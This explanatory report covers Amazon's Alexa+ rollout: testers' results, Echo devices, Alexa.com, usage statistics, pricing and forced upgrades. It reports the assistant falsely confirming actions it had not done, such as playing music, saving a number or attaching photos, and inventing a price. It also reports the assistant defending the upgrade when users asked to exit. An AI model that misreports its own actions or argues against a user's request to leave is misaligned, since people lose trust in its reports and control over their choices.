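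Testers also liked making routines by talking. Tuohy wanted dimmed lights, relaxing music and a thermostat setting at six every evening, and also whenever she asked. After a couple of minutes of discussion, Alexa+ had built two routines, because each can have only one trigger, and the evening one ran on schedule. Wroclawski got a routine that lights his backyard when a camera detects motion at night. Panay had urged Del Rey not to underestimate this feature, and the tests support his view that setup had become much easier. He said a routine to dim the lights every night at 8:30 and then lock the doors used to take at least a dozen and a half steps in the Alexa app.

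Amazon had promised in March that existing routines would keep working, but Tuohy had trouble with one that started her Bosch coffee maker when she asked Alexa to make her a coffee. Alexa+ replied that it couldn't make coffee. It had taken the words as a request to do the job itself, whereas the old system would have matched them to the routine. She got her coffee by asking for the routine by name, and a second cup by telling Alexa+ to ask the machine. The next morning it told her, "I can't run Routines on demand."

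By late September she was still struggling with the coffee machine and had a worse problem with her bathroom fan. "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" used to work, but now Alexa+ either said that it needed to create a routine, which it then didn't run, or turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried a dozen times without getting a consistent response. Alexa+ had turned on Wroclawski's fan in response to a hint, so it was evidently better at inferring that someone wanted a fan on than at turning it off on time.

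Older and less common devices caused trouble too. TechRadar's tester had to reset his first Amazon smart plug before Alexa+ would work with it. But Alexa+ also talked him through a lasting fix for a security light that had misbehaved for years. The Verge reported in June that early users on Reddit and Facebook were generally positive. However, one had lost access to some temperature sensors, and another went back to the original Alexa because the new one couldn't control an air fryer.

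### Music, timers and alarms

The problems were most visible in these everyday tasks. When Del Rey asked for Spotify without naming the Echo Show in front of him, Alexa+ said it was playing when it wasn't. An Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default device in the Alexa app. Del Rey gave up after looking for about ten minutes, but acknowledged that he might have missed a setting.

In late September Tuohy waited more than ten seconds for a song or the weather, and up to 15 for some requests. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough, which she attributed to local connections. Daniel Rausch told the Times that an early internal version had taken more than 30 seconds to play a song, so the delay had shortened. But 15 seconds is more than seven times the "couple of seconds max" that Rupanagudi later gave as the limit for a much more complicated request.

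Timers mostly worked, and sometimes better than before. The Times writer set three kitchen timers, for 15, 25 and 45 minutes, with a single sentence. While cooking, Tuohy asked Alexa+ how long the salmon needed, then told it to set a timer "for that". Engadget's reviewer set a 30-minute timer on Alexa+, Siri and Google Assistant, then asked each to change it to 25 minutes. Siri and Google Assistant started again at 25 minutes. Alexa+ subtracted the half minute that had already passed and continued from about 24 minutes and 30 seconds, which is right if the food is already cooking.

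The Times writer complained most about alarms. He had asked the old Alexa to cancel one hundreds of times without a problem, but Alexa+ didn't respond. In a later Notebookcheck test, Alexa+ deleted a timer, apparently after picking up part of a conversation. Tom's Guide's *Alexa reviewer pans new AI* reports that Alexa+ played a Pitbull song when TheStreet's Cody Kline asked about the weather.

### Bookings

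Three testers described ordering an Uber by voice. Del Rey's order went through smoothly once he had linked his account. Engadget's reviewer got a ride, but Alexa+ chose the wrong pickup point and the first driver cancelled because she wasn't there. Wroclawski's order had the wrong home address and the wrong destination. He suspected that he had entered his address incorrectly, but when he asked Alexa+ what it was, it gave the right one, which it had failed to use in the order.

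Restaurant bookings depended on whether the restaurant used OpenTable. Wroclawski found a local Italian place and booked it without difficulty, and the Times writer counted restaurant reservations among the features he liked. Del Rey wanted a new sushi restaurant that used a different service, and Alexa+ could only give him the phone number. Tom's Guide's tester in New Jersey also asked for sushi and got suggestions in New York City, about 15 miles away. Panay told Del Rey that more partnerships were coming but wouldn't name any. Grubhub was still listed as coming soon when Wroclawski tested.

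Booking by voice may not be worthwhile even when it works. Del Rey narrowed down the cheapest tickets for a soccer match in four minutes of talking, but wondered whether his phone would have been quicker. Bishop still found it easier to order dinner or arrange a repair on a computer or in an app.

### Facts, documents and shopping

Alexa+ handled recent news well in TechRadar's test. It could describe a phone that Donald Trump's sons had announced hours earlier, and it knew the New York Mets' record. Details such as prices were less reliable. It told Tuohy that a two-day ticket to the Dollywood theme park was $42 a day, or $84 in all, but the park charged $122 on its website. Amazon acknowledged that accurate real-time information was a "known limitation". When the Times writer asked for the box grater that Wirecutter, a product-review site, recommends, Alexa+ confidently named the wrong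 one, though he noticed before ordering it. It also gave Wroclawski the wrong day for a snowstorm.

Two testers each forwarded a school email to Alexa+. Bishop asked what students should bring on the first day and got a full, useful answer from the attachment. TechCrunch's tester asked Alexa+ to add the important dates to her calendar, and it added only three of the 12 listed under the heading "Important Dates". A parent who relied on the assistant would have missed the other nine. Answering a question with one answer in the text is easier than finding every item on a list, and omissions are hard to notice without reading the email.

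Bishop also photographed a street poster for a market, and Alexa+ extracted the details and scheduled a reminder. But Alexa+ couldn't find a research paper that the Times writer had emailed.

Testers had trouble with shopping, which should have been Amazon's strength. Ulanoff showed Alexa+ a pair of shoes and asked for something just like them, but it suggested shoes that looked different, some of them for women. It set up price alerts for TechCrunch's tester but did not respond when she asked what one of the products cost. The journalist Casey Newton complained in August that his Echo Show 5 "constantly invites you to spend money with Amazon", according to Futurism.

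### Old faults and new ones

Several of these problems predate Alexa+. The original Alexa also lost Tuohy's recipes while she was cooking and required exact device names. TechRadar's tester still had to call his backyard camera "Outdoor" to see it. Wroclawski had stopped relying on the Alexa app about two years earlier because it was slow and buggy, and he found it largely unchanged. The full-screen advertisements on his Echo Show were not new either.

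The failures with the alarm, the coffee routine and the bathroom fan were new, because the same people had used the same commands successfully before. The long waits for music and the invented ticket price were also new. Siegler, who had read about a dozen reviews, complained that they all called Alexa+ an upgrade while describing a downgrade. His complaint is fair for the basic commands, but it overlooks the gains in conversation and in controlling several devices, which even the harsher testers confirmed.

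Alexa+ repeatedly said it had done things it hadn't, a new fault that deserves more attention than the reviewers gave it. It told Del Rey that his music was playing, and TechCrunch's tester that it had saved a number she hadn't given. Engadget's reviewer asked it to email her the photos it had taken through the Echo Show's camera. It promised to include them, then sent an email that had no photos and described a ceiling fan she doesn't own. A language model can write "I've done that" whether or not the action succeeded, so the software has to check the result before the model reports it. A false confirmation can do more harm than a refusal, because someone may rely on an alarm that was never set.

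Amazon's executives treated the faults as temporary. Rausch told the Times that "we've got some edges to sand" and that many flaws would disappear as more features came online. He also blamed habit, since longtime users had learned to phrase requests to suit the old system. Milanesi went further and called users' habits a bigger hurdle than the technology. Habit explains why people don't try new features, but not why a command that someone had used for years stopped working.

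In early July Panay told Del Rey that feedback was "overwhelmingly positive" and that Alexa+ had become "part of the kitchen conversation" in his own family. He mentioned "a few corner cases" to Ulanoff. He may have been right about the feedback, since TechRadar's *The Alexa+ rollout is finally happening* found mixed reactions on Reddit in June but judged that most users seemed satisfied. But problems with playing a song or cancelling an alarm are hardly corner cases for a smart speaker, and by Panay's own rule they meant that Alexa+ had broken things.

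### What a dozen households can establish

A test in one home can prove that a fault exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. One of the three Uber orders went smoothly, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The testers didn't count their requests, so nobody can calculate what share failed. Nearly all the testers were technology writers with Echo Shows, while many Amazon customers have a small speaker without a screen.

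Agreement between households is more informative. Both testers who described saving a frequent flyer number had trouble. If the fault had affected only one home in 20, the chance of both having it would have been 1 in 400. The true odds are less extreme because others who saved a number without trouble may not have mentioned it, but the fault was probably common, and it lasted from June to August.

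Later tests found some improvement. Alexa+ didn't recognise the motorised curtain in Wroclawski's kitchen at first, but could operate it weeks later. Document uploads, which had failed when he started, also began to work. He was pleased enough to stop moving his smart home to other systems. Tom's Guide's *I've been using Alexa+ for 3 months*, from the autumn, called Alexa+ "a big step forward" but "not quite flawless yet". Tuohy's reviews are the best evidence of change over the summer because she tested the same home twice, and she was more critical in September than in July. That may partly reflect the difference between a first day and a few months of daily use.

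The largest count comes from the summer of 2026, after early access, when the technology reviewer David Pogue, publishing as pogueman, gave an 11-inch Echo Show 135 tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. Many came from Amazon's own list of things to try, and the device got about half of the 135 right. Calendar commands worked flawlessly and he could order an Uber by voice, but requests for particular songs failed for hours because Alexa+ treated his Spotify account as a free one without telling him. The result doesn't represent the success rate in an ordinary household, which asks for more timers and fewer advertised novelties. Amazon replied that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having" and said it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

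Like TechCrunch's reviewer in August 2025, Pogue asked Alexa+ where to find the history of his requests. Both times, it directed the reviewer to menu options that did not exist.

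## September 2025 to January 2026: new devices, the web version and tens of millions of users

By the autumn of 2025, Americans could get Alexa+ either by joining the waitlist or by buying the right device. Owners of the larger Echo Shows had received invitations first from the start. On 30 September Amazon announced four new Echo devices, and PPC Land (2025) reported that buyers would get Alexa+ as soon as they set one up. Over the next four months Amazon also brought the assistant to more televisions, to Canada and to the web, and the number of customers it claimed rose from "millions" to "tens of millions".

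### Four Echoes built for Alexa+

These devices were the "beautiful hardware" that Jassy had promised for the autumn.

| Device | Price | Screen | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot Max | $99.99 | No | AZ3 |
| Echo Studio | $219.99 | No | AZ3 Pro |
| Echo Show 8 | $179.99 | Yes | AZ3 Pro |
| Echo Show 11 | $219.99 | Yes | AZ3 Pro |

The two speakers, which have no screens, went on sale first, and the two Echo Shows followed on 12 November. Amazon promoted the speakers as good ways to use Alexa+, although its representatives had said in February that the company still had to work out how to deliver it by voice alone.

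Amazon says the AZ3 chip helps an Echo filter out background noise and improves wake-word detection "by over 50%", but doesn't explain the percentage. A speaker that already detects its wake word nine times out of ten can't detect it 50% more often, so Amazon probably means that an Echo with the new chip misses the word less than half as often, perhaps in noisy rooms.

The AZ3 Pro can also run language models and vision transformers, which analyse images. Amazon said the AI part of both chips was designed for "AI edge models of the future", meaning models that run on the device, so buyers were paying partly for hardware meant to run software that did not exist yet. The large models behind Alexa+ still ran on Amazon's servers.

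The sensors made more difference in daily use. Amazon's Omnisense system combines the 13-megapixel camera on the Echo Shows with sound, ultrasound, an accelerometer and two kinds of Wi-Fi sensing. One of these measures how a radio signal changes as it crosses the room. A moving body disturbs the signal, so the software can tell that somebody is there. Amazon's examples, neither of which requires anyone to speak, were a morning routine that starts when Alexa recognises a particular person and a warning that the garage door is still unlocked after 10 p.m. Recognition of family members had not been ready in March, but Amazon now advertised Echo Shows that greet people who walk up to them.

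Alexa+ already ran on much older Echoes, so none of this hardware was necessary to use it. Someone who bought an Echo Dot Max mainly for the assistant was paying $99.99 to skip the waiting list. Early access ended on 4 February, so a customer who bought an Echo Show 8 the day it went on sale got Alexa+ at most 12 weeks before everyone else in the country. After early access ended, buyers without Prime had to pay for the full service.

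### Televisions, cars and a coffee machine

Amazon's new Fire TV sets, announced that autumn and shipped from a month later, also came with access to Alexa+, and the cheapest cost $159.99. The new $39.99 Fire TV Stick 4K Select did not come with access, and Amazon said only that it would support Alexa+ "soon". Among existing products, eCoustics listed the Fire TV Cube, two earlier 4K sticks and some Panasonic and Hisense televisions as compatible. Owners could now ask for a particular scene in thousands of Prime Video films, a feature that was still missing in June.

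In early January 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Amazon announced that Samsung would add Alexa+ to its televisions. PPC Land (2026) reported that early access would start late that month on models from 2021 to 2025 that already had the original Alexa. Amazon (2026) called this the first time that Alexa+ was built into a third-party device. It did not count the Panasonic and Hisense sets, presumably because they run Amazon's own Fire TV software.

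The other announcements at CES were mostly plans for 2026. BMW planned to use the technology behind Alexa+ in its own assistant, which answers to "Hey BMW", starting with models such as the iX3. Oura planned to let customers ask about the sleep data from its rings. Tuohy had spent much of the summer trying to get a Bosch machine to make her coffee, and the company now promised voice control of its 800 Series coffee machines.

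Amazon continued to describe Alexa+ as connected to "tens of thousands" of services and devices. Panay gave a more useful number in December, when he told a Fortune conference that more than 150 partners were helping with tasks such as restaurant bookings and rides. He also acknowledged that there was more work to do in signing up others, according to *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025). His figure suggests that the larger total consisted mostly of compatible devices.

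### The start in Canada

Canada was the first country outside the United States to get Alexa+, as Engadget's *Amazon Alexa+ is now available in Canada* noted. Amazon began with a closed test. iPhone in Canada's *Alexa+ Now in External Beta Testing in Canada* (2025) reported on 1 October that the company had invited some customers with different smart-home equipment to try a localised version.

Early access began in Canada on 20 November, with the same two routes in as in the United States. Amazon sent invitations every week, according to Now Toronto, and WiFi HiFi advised buying an eligible new Echo to be among the first to get access. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Launches in Canada and is Available Now* (2025) said the rollout would proceed in waves "over the coming months". The service was free during early access and would then cost C$27.99 a month, or nothing extra with Prime.

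Amazon first opened the programme only to English speakers, then added French on 11 June 2026, when Alexa+ became available to all Canadians. In an updated version of its announcement, Amazon (2025) says Canadian customers had spoken French to Alexa more than 450 million times in the preceding year and had interacted with it over 20 billion times in three years. French therefore made up roughly 7% of an average year's interactions. Canadians also had fewer services to choose from. OpenTable and CBC News worked, but Amazon's June update still listed Yelp, Uber Eats, Suno and Tripadvisor as coming soon.

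### From invitations to automatic upgrades

At the Fortune conference on 8 December, Panay said that Alexa+ was becoming available that week to people on what Gerut called a "lengthy" waitlist and to anyone with an Echo. Taken literally, this would have ended the need for an invitation two months before the US general release. But in a TechCrunch interview at CES a month later, reprinted by BusinessGhana, Rausch said Amazon had no exact date for a release to everyone and was concentrating on Prime members.

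Panay was probably describing the start of a much faster rollout. By 30 December, PiunikaWeb (2025) was reporting that Amazon had begun switching people to Alexa+ without asking. VICE published the message that appeared on their devices, which told Prime members that they would get Alexa+ for free and that the upgrade "won't require any action from you".

Prime members could not refuse the upgrade in advance, as TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* pointed out. They had to let it happen and then say "Alexa, exit Alexa+" to get the old assistant back. PiunikaWeb cited users who said that Alexa+ couldn't read their Kindle books aloud, a good reason to switch back for people who can't easily read a screen. Amazon had said in February 2025 that customers would have to opt in to early access, but these Prime members could only opt out after the upgrade.

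### Alexa.com

Early access began without a web version. In December 2025 Amazon opened Alexa.com to some early access customers, and GeekWire's reviewer found it "quite useful". On 5 January 2026 Amazon extended it to all early access customers, though they had to opt in, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

The site looks much like ChatGPT. Users type into a chat window, and a sidebar links to their earlier conversations, calendar, shopping lists and uploaded files. Controls for lights, locks and cameras are in the same window. The site shares its memory with the other versions of Alexa+. In one of Amazon's examples, someone pastes a link to a recipe and asks Alexa+ to adapt it to the family's diet. Alexa+ puts the ingredients on the shopping list, and later an Echo Show in the kitchen displays the steps and runs the timers.

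A speaker is badly suited to the first half of that job. Amazon also suggested asking for a week's menu with breakfast, lunch and dinner, which makes 21 meals. An Echo user would have to listen to all 21 and remember which ones to change, but someone reading the menu on a page can find the meals that contain fish in a few seconds. A person at work can also type a question about a contract that they would not want to ask aloud.

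Amazon also had to reach people who didn't own a speaker or weren't near one. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude needed only a browser or a phone. Thurrott's *Alexa+ Web App is Now Available for All Early Access Users* said that Alexa+ had still lacked a simple way to use it without an Alexa device.

The website accepted only typed requests and couldn't play music, according to Notebookcheck. It therefore lacked two of the things people used an Echo for most, and had to compete with chatbots largely on its links to smart-home devices and Amazon's stores.

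Accounts of who could use the site differ. Amazon's announcement mentions only customers who already had early access, but Harding (2026), in *Amazon Alexa+ released to the general public via an early access website*, wrote that anyone could try the assistant there. Both may be partly right if the site let new people sign up for early access without owning a device. Thurrott said the web version was available in Canada, while MobileSyrup said it was not available there yet. MobileSyrup is more likely to be right because it is a Canadian site.

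### What "tens of millions" counts

Amazon said in its announcement of Alexa.com that Alexa+ had "scaled to tens of millions of customers". It had claimed only "millions" on 30 September, so the number of customers must have at least doubled in 14 weeks. Growth from two million to 20 million over that period would mean doubling about every 29 days.

The phrase could refer to people who had access, people who had tried Alexa+ at least once, or people who used it regularly. Amazon's own wording varied:

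- **January 2026, announcement:** Alexa+ had "scaled to" tens of millions of customers.
- **January 2026, TechCrunch's report from CES:** tens of millions "can opt in" to the upgrade.
- **February 2026, announcement of general availability:** tens of millions "joined" early access.

TechCrunch's version is the most modest. It clearly describes access, and people who can opt in may never have done so. "Joined" suggests that people took some action, but Amazon had by then upgraded many Prime members who took none, and it may have counted them too. Amazon said in February that "millions" quickly asked for access and that tens of millions joined "over time", so a large group may have joined without asking.

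Rausch used the phrase in another way at CES, referring to "tens of millions of customers already engaging continuously". He was listing Alexa's advantages over newer assistants, including how familiar people were with it, so he may well have meant everyone who talked to any version of Alexa, although "engaging continuously" suggests regular use.

The size of the figure also suggests that it counts people with access to Alexa+, not regular users. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, which is half of the roughly 40 million active Echo users implied by Amazon's 2024 documents. Including Fire TV owners and growth since 2024 would make the share smaller. Still, it would be surprising if close to half of Amazon's active Echo customers regularly used a product that most of them could not get three months earlier. It is more plausible that Amazon had offered it to them or switched it on.

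Amazon did not publish the number of people who used Alexa+ in a given week or month, though it must have that figure. It is also unclear whether a "customer" is a person or an Amazon account, so a family of five might count as one customer or as five.

### The 97% of devices

"Ninety-seven percent of devices we ever shipped can support Alexa+," Rausch told TechCrunch at CES. He also gave the total number of devices sold as more than 600 million. Applied to that total, the remaining 3% comes to

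0.03 × 600 million = 18 million devices

that will never run Alexa+. Many of them are no longer in use, since they are mostly Amazon's oldest models, including the first Echo.

Stuff explains that the percentage refers to the number of Amazon's own devices sold, not the number of models, so a model that sold badly hardly affects it. The 600 million may be a broader count, because Amazon's term, "Alexa-enabled devices", could include speakers and televisions from other companies. If so, fewer than 18 million of Amazon's own devices are excluded, but few of the other companies' products could run Alexa+ in January 2026.

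Rausch's "can" may also have covered devices that did not yet support Alexa+. BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+* listed the Echo Hub, Echo Auto and Echo Buds as devices that did not yet support it but might later. If Rausch included them in the 97%, the share that already supported Alexa+ when he spoke was lower.

His figure looks surprisingly good compared with internal documents from 2024, in which employees expected the new Alexa to exclude devices that nearly 10% of active Echo users relied on. One would expect the affected share to be lower among active users than among all devices ever sold, because old devices are more likely to be unused. Amazon may have made more models compatible after 2024. The 2024 figure also counts users while Rausch's counts devices, so someone with three Echoes, one of them too old, is an affected user with only one affected device. Rausch's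 figure is therefore a fair guide to whether most owners would have to buy new hardware, but it gives little idea of how many households would lose something.

### Twice the conversations, three times the purchases

To show that people liked Alexa+, Amazon mostly cited how many times more they used it. In September 2025 it said that early access customers were talking to Alexa "over 2x more", and in January 2026 it gave similar figures for purchases and recipes. It kept citing such figures after early access, in an interview with Modern Retail (2026), in a post by its head of Fire TV quoted in Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches on Fire TV Devices Outside of the US*, and in Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), written for developers.

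| Date | Customers | Use compared with the original Alexa |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Early access | Over 2 times the talking |
| January 2026 | All Alexa+ | 2 times the conversations, 3 times the purchases, 5 times the recipe requests |
| February 2026 | All Alexa+ | More than 2 times the interactions overall |
| March 2026 | Not specified | 2 times the talking, 3 times the purchases on devices |
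| 2026 | Fire TV in the US | 2.5 times the talking |
| June 2026 | Canada | 2 times the engagement, 1.6 times the smart-home use, 5 times the recipe requests |
| July 2026 | Not specified | 2 to 3 times the engagement |

Some of these statements explicitly compare Alexa+ with the original Alexa, while others give no point of comparison. None specifies whose use of the original Alexa Amazon measured, or when. Amazon could have compared the same people before and after they switched, or Alexa+ customers with everyone who still had the old version.

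The choice matters because early access customers were not typical. Suppose the average household made 10 requests a day to the original Alexa, while the enthusiasts who signed up for Alexa+ had always made 20. If the enthusiasts still made 20 after switching, Amazon could truthfully report that Alexa+ customers used Alexa twice as much as other people, even though switching had not increased their use.

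Comparing the same people before and after would avoid that problem, but would still include use driven by novelty, because people try out new gadgets and Amazon gave them lists of things to ask. Use was also rising before Alexa+ existed, by 20% in 2024 according to Panay. If that trend continued and Amazon compared one year with the next, a doubling would include about 20% growth that would have happened without Alexa+. Recipe use and purchases are also seasonal, and the January figures came just after Thanksgiving and Christmas.

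People who dislike Alexa+ can also return to the original Alexa, which removes them from the average. For example, if customers each make 10 requests a day, half might love Alexa+ and go up to 20, while the other half drop to five and then switch back. Average use would have doubled among those who stayed, but risen to only 12.5 requests a day among everyone who tried it.

More conversation doesn't always mean users are more satisfied. A clarifying question turns one task into two exchanges, and testers in the summer of 2025 had to repeat some commands many times. If Amazon counts each attempt as an interaction, those repeats raised its total. Amazon has not said how it defines an interaction or a conversation.

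Amazon is probably right that many people talked to Alexa+ more than they had to the old version. If enthusiasm among the first volunteers explained the doubling, the multiple should have fallen as millions of ordinary customers joined, many of them without asking. Instead, it stayed at about two from September to March, and in July, when anyone in the United States could use Alexa+, Amazon put it at two to three. Amazon also told Modern Retail that interactions were still growing every week, with no plateau after an "initial honeymoon phase", but this is weak evidence if it refers to the total, since the number of customers was growing too.

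The claim about purchases is much weaker evidence of how people behaved, because few of them had shopped by voice before. PPC Land noted that voice shopping had long fallen short of predictions, since customers mostly prefer to look at products before they buy. If 100 households had made five purchases a month between them, three times as many would still be only 15. Recipe requests may have started from a similarly low level. Smart-home control was already common, so its smaller rise of 60% in the Canadian figures probably represents many more requests.

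Amazon was unusually well placed to make a fair comparison because it had admitted people from a waitlist in waves. At any time in 2025, some volunteers had Alexa+ while others, just as keen, were still waiting. Comparing the two groups over the same weeks would have removed most of the effect of enthusiasm and all of the effect of the season, but Amazon has not published such a comparison.

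## February 2026: the end of the waitlist and the start of charging

On 4 February 2026 Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. Until then, people had needed a place on the waitlist or a newer Echo, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Amazon also began charging non-Prime members for voice use that day, while Prime members still paid nothing extra.

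Amazon (2026) revised its announcement on 1 September "to better describe the Alexa+ tier details", but the terms don't seem to have changed. Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users*, written on the day of the release, lists the same three plans, price and restrictions.

### Three ways to use Alexa+

| | With Prime | Subscription without Prime | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
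| Price | $14.99 a month or $139 a year, for all of Prime | $19.99 a month | Nothing |
| Cost of 12 months | $139 to $179.88 | $239.88 | Nothing |
| Echo and other Alexa devices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alexa.com and the phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes, by text only |
| Amount of use | Unlimited | Unlimited | Limited, but Amazon did not publish the limit |

Prime was the cheapest way to get the full service, even for a single month. Engadget's *Alexa+ is now available nationwide* notes that first-time members could try Prime free for 30 days. The separate subscription, which Amazon calls Alexa+ Standard, made sense only for people who objected to Prime itself.

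Accounts of the free plan differ a little. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* reports that it would have all the features of the paid plan, within limits, while Amazon recommends it for quick answers, planning and research. Amazon's list of things Alexa+ can do on any plan includes shopping, restaurant bookings and family calendars, but not smart-home control. Tom's Guide could not get Amazon to say how much use the free plan allowed.

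Daniel Rausch promoted unlimited use as the main attraction for Prime members. He told GeekWire that students and others "bounce around between different chat assistants" as they use up each one's free allowance. Prime members with no other AI subscription could now avoid this. But Alexa.com still lagged behind its rivals in some respects. When GeekWire's reporter tried to upload an interview transcript, some old articles and Amazon's announcement, the site took only one document at a time. Once the files were uploaded, he could ask about them through his Echo.

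Rausch also said that 76% of what customers did with Alexa+ was unavailable in any other AI. The figure comes from Amazon's internal data, and his examples included smart-home control and music discovery. The original Alexa could already switch on lights and play music, so the figure may mostly reflect people using their speakers as before, and it doesn't show that three-quarters of requests depended on the new models.

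The website mattered because most Prime members probably didn't use Alexa. GeekWire cites a Consumer Intelligence Research Partners estimate of more than 200 million individual Prime members in the United States. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* forecasts that 22.7% of the US population, or roughly 77 million people, will use Alexa in 2026. If both estimates are about right, well over 100 million members didn't use Alexa, and the new benefit was useful to them mainly as a chatbot.

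### What each household gained or lost

| Household | Before 4 February | From 4 February |
|---|---|---|
| Prime, already using Alexa+ | Full Alexa+, free | No change |
| Prime, still waiting | Original Alexa | Full Alexa+ at no extra charge |
| No Prime, using Alexa+ on an Echo | Full Alexa+, free | Original Alexa on the Echo and free text chat, or full Alexa+ for a fee |
| No Prime, never admitted | Original Alexa | Original Alexa and free text chat |

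Prime members on the waitlist gained the most. The only clear losers were households without Prime that had been using Alexa+ on an Echo. They could keep it there by paying $19.99 a month or joining Prime. Otherwise they could type questions on a phone or computer, up to the undisclosed limit, but could no longer speak to Alexa+ on the Echo. Speaking to it was surely the main reason many of them used it, since an Echo is useful when someone's hands are full.

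Non-members had some warning, because Amazon had announced the price a year earlier. Consumer Reports told readers that non-members would pay $20 a month after early access, which Amazon had said would run "through at least January 2026". Early access ended four days into February, so Amazon kept its word, but it had never given these households an exact date. Its February announcement doesn't mention a grace period for them.

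An Echo didn't stop working when its owner declined to pay. Amazon explains on its help page *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* that a device "goes back to the original Alexa" when the Alexa+ benefits end. The page covers cancellation and doesn't mention early access, but the rule is general, and it would be odd if Amazon had treated early access users worse than people who cancel. Early access users who declined to pay could therefore almost certainly keep the old assistant for free.

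When Amazon returns a device from Alexa+ to the original Alexa, it switches on Follow-Up Mode, which keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after an answer so that the person can make another request without the wake word. Alexa+ users are used to this, but anyone who had the setting off before the upgrade has to say "turn off Follow-Up Mode" to restore it.

Amazon did not say in its announcement how long it would keep the original Alexa running. It had good reasons to do so for some time, because some of its oldest devices can't run Alexa+ and most non-members were unlikely to pay. At least for this period, Amazon did have to run two complete systems side by side, as the former manager had concluded before November 2023.

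### Upgrades that nobody requested

Prime members who wanted Alexa+ could get it by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" or by logging in at Alexa.com. Amazon upgraded many others automatically, starting before general availability. These automatic upgrades had begun by 30 December, when PiunikaWeb described them, although Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* dates them to mid-January.

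Amazon notified these members by email. According to Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*, the company wrote that "we will update the devices registered to this account", so the change applied to a whole household at once. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reports that a second email confirmed the upgrade was complete. Settings and preferences carried over, but not every feature did. Amazon promised only "a curated selection of popular features from the original Alexa", so less popular ones could disappear.

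PiunikaWeb suggested that Amazon had turned to automatic upgrades because too few people were accepting its invitations. It offered no figures, and within a week Amazon was claiming tens of millions of customers. But the suggestion is hard to rule out, because Amazon has never published the share of invited customers who accepted. EMARKETER mentions a commercial motive, describing Alexa+ as Amazon's hub for advertising on connected devices.

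In *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, Ticong (2026) reviewed complaints on Reddit and found that the strongest were about permission rather than cost. Many users said they noticed the upgrade only when Alexa's voice or behaviour changed, and then looked for a way to reverse it. They wanted to be able to refuse the upgrade beforehand instead of having to undo it afterwards.

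Other complaints were about the assistant itself. Some people on Reddit reported slow responses and trouble with simple requests, such as playing Christmas songs, while others found Alexa+ more capable than its predecessor. TechRadar reported objections to lost functions, advertising and what it called a "Valley Girl" cadence in the new voice. EMARKETER, citing PCMag, says some customers complained of responses they hadn't asked for and a sense of being monitored. Some of the people who heard the new voice had not read the email.

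The January email offered only a way back to the old Alexa, and both Android Authority and TechRadar wrote that nobody could refuse the upgrade beforehand. On 4 February, however, Amazon's Rausch said that customers could opt out of the upgrade or go back to the old Alexa afterwards, according to *Amazon rolls out Alexa Plus nationwide and launches a new free tier* (Tuohy, 2026). Tom's Guide also called upgrading voluntary and said that people would see prompts on their devices.

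Amazon may have changed its practice by February, or Rausch may have meant members who had not yet been upgraded. Neither Tuohy nor Tom's Guide explains how someone could refuse the upgrade in advance. For members upgraded in late December and January, the earlier reports are more convincing because they are based on the message Amazon sent.

### Getting the old Alexa back

Users could leave by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+" and return by saying "Alexa, enter Alexa+". On its help page, Amazon also gives the phrase "End Alexa+" and describes how to leave through its website. A Prime member who does so loses access immediately, while a paying subscriber who cancels keeps it until the end of the billing period. The free chat on the web and in the app can't be switched off.

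TechRadar called leaving Alexa+ "a very easy process", but Ticong reports that for some Reddit users, the assistant ignored or misunderstood the command, even after several attempts. A handful of users said it explained or defended the benefits of the upgrade instead of carrying out their request.

A language model may take "exit Alexa+" as the start of a conversation about Alexa+, which is a more ordinary explanation for this than sales pressure. Tuohy's coffee routine had failed in much the same way the previous summer. Amazon could have avoided the problem by having ordinary code catch the phrase before it reached a model. Perhaps it tried this, and the code missed variations in wording. Either way, the command for leaving a service should be among its most reliable.

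One Reddit user said the old assistant "flooded" them with ads after they switched back to it from Alexa+, so they returned to Alexa+. Another claimed that setting the device to Canadian English stopped the ads. Android Authority reported both accounts without testing them. They are weak evidence that Amazon showed more ads to people who left Alexa+, especially since ads on Echo Shows predated Alexa+ and other customers cited ads as a reason for leaving it.

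Amazon did not disclose how many people switched back from Alexa+. The number can't be estimated from the complaints, because people who are content with an upgrade seldom write about it. Even 1% of 20 million customers would be 200,000 people, easily enough to fill the forums, so the same threads could have appeared whether 1% or 20% had switched back.

### The numbers Amazon kept to itself

Amazon repeated in February that tens of millions of customers had joined early access, and again gave no count of regular users. After it began charging, it also did not announce how many people were paying $19.99 a month.

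Few people probably subscribe to Alexa+ separately, since Prime costs less. Even a million people paying for a full year would bring in only about $240 million, and the Alexa division had reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. Most people who used the full service presumably had it through Prime, so Amazon still had to recover the cost elsewhere. TechRepublic therefore overstated the change when it described the fee as a shift away from Amazon's old approach, in which Alexa lost money but helped to sell devices and other services.

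Amazon also did not disclose what Alexa+ costs to run, and whether it can afford to offer unlimited use depends heavily on that cost. If a household made 20 requests a day, or 600 a month, and the average request cost Amazon a tenth of a cent, the household would cost 60 cents a month. At one cent per request, it would cost $6, which is 40% of the monthly Prime fee. Both per-request costs are hypothetical, and Amazon has published nothing that would show which is closer.

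### More free uses at home

Over the following months Amazon loosened its rule that people without Prime had to pay for anything beyond text chat. On 13 May 2026 it merged Rufus, the AI assistant in its online shop, into Alexa+ under the name Alexa for Shopping. US customers could use it in the Amazon app, on the website and on Echo devices, and did not need Prime or an Echo, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

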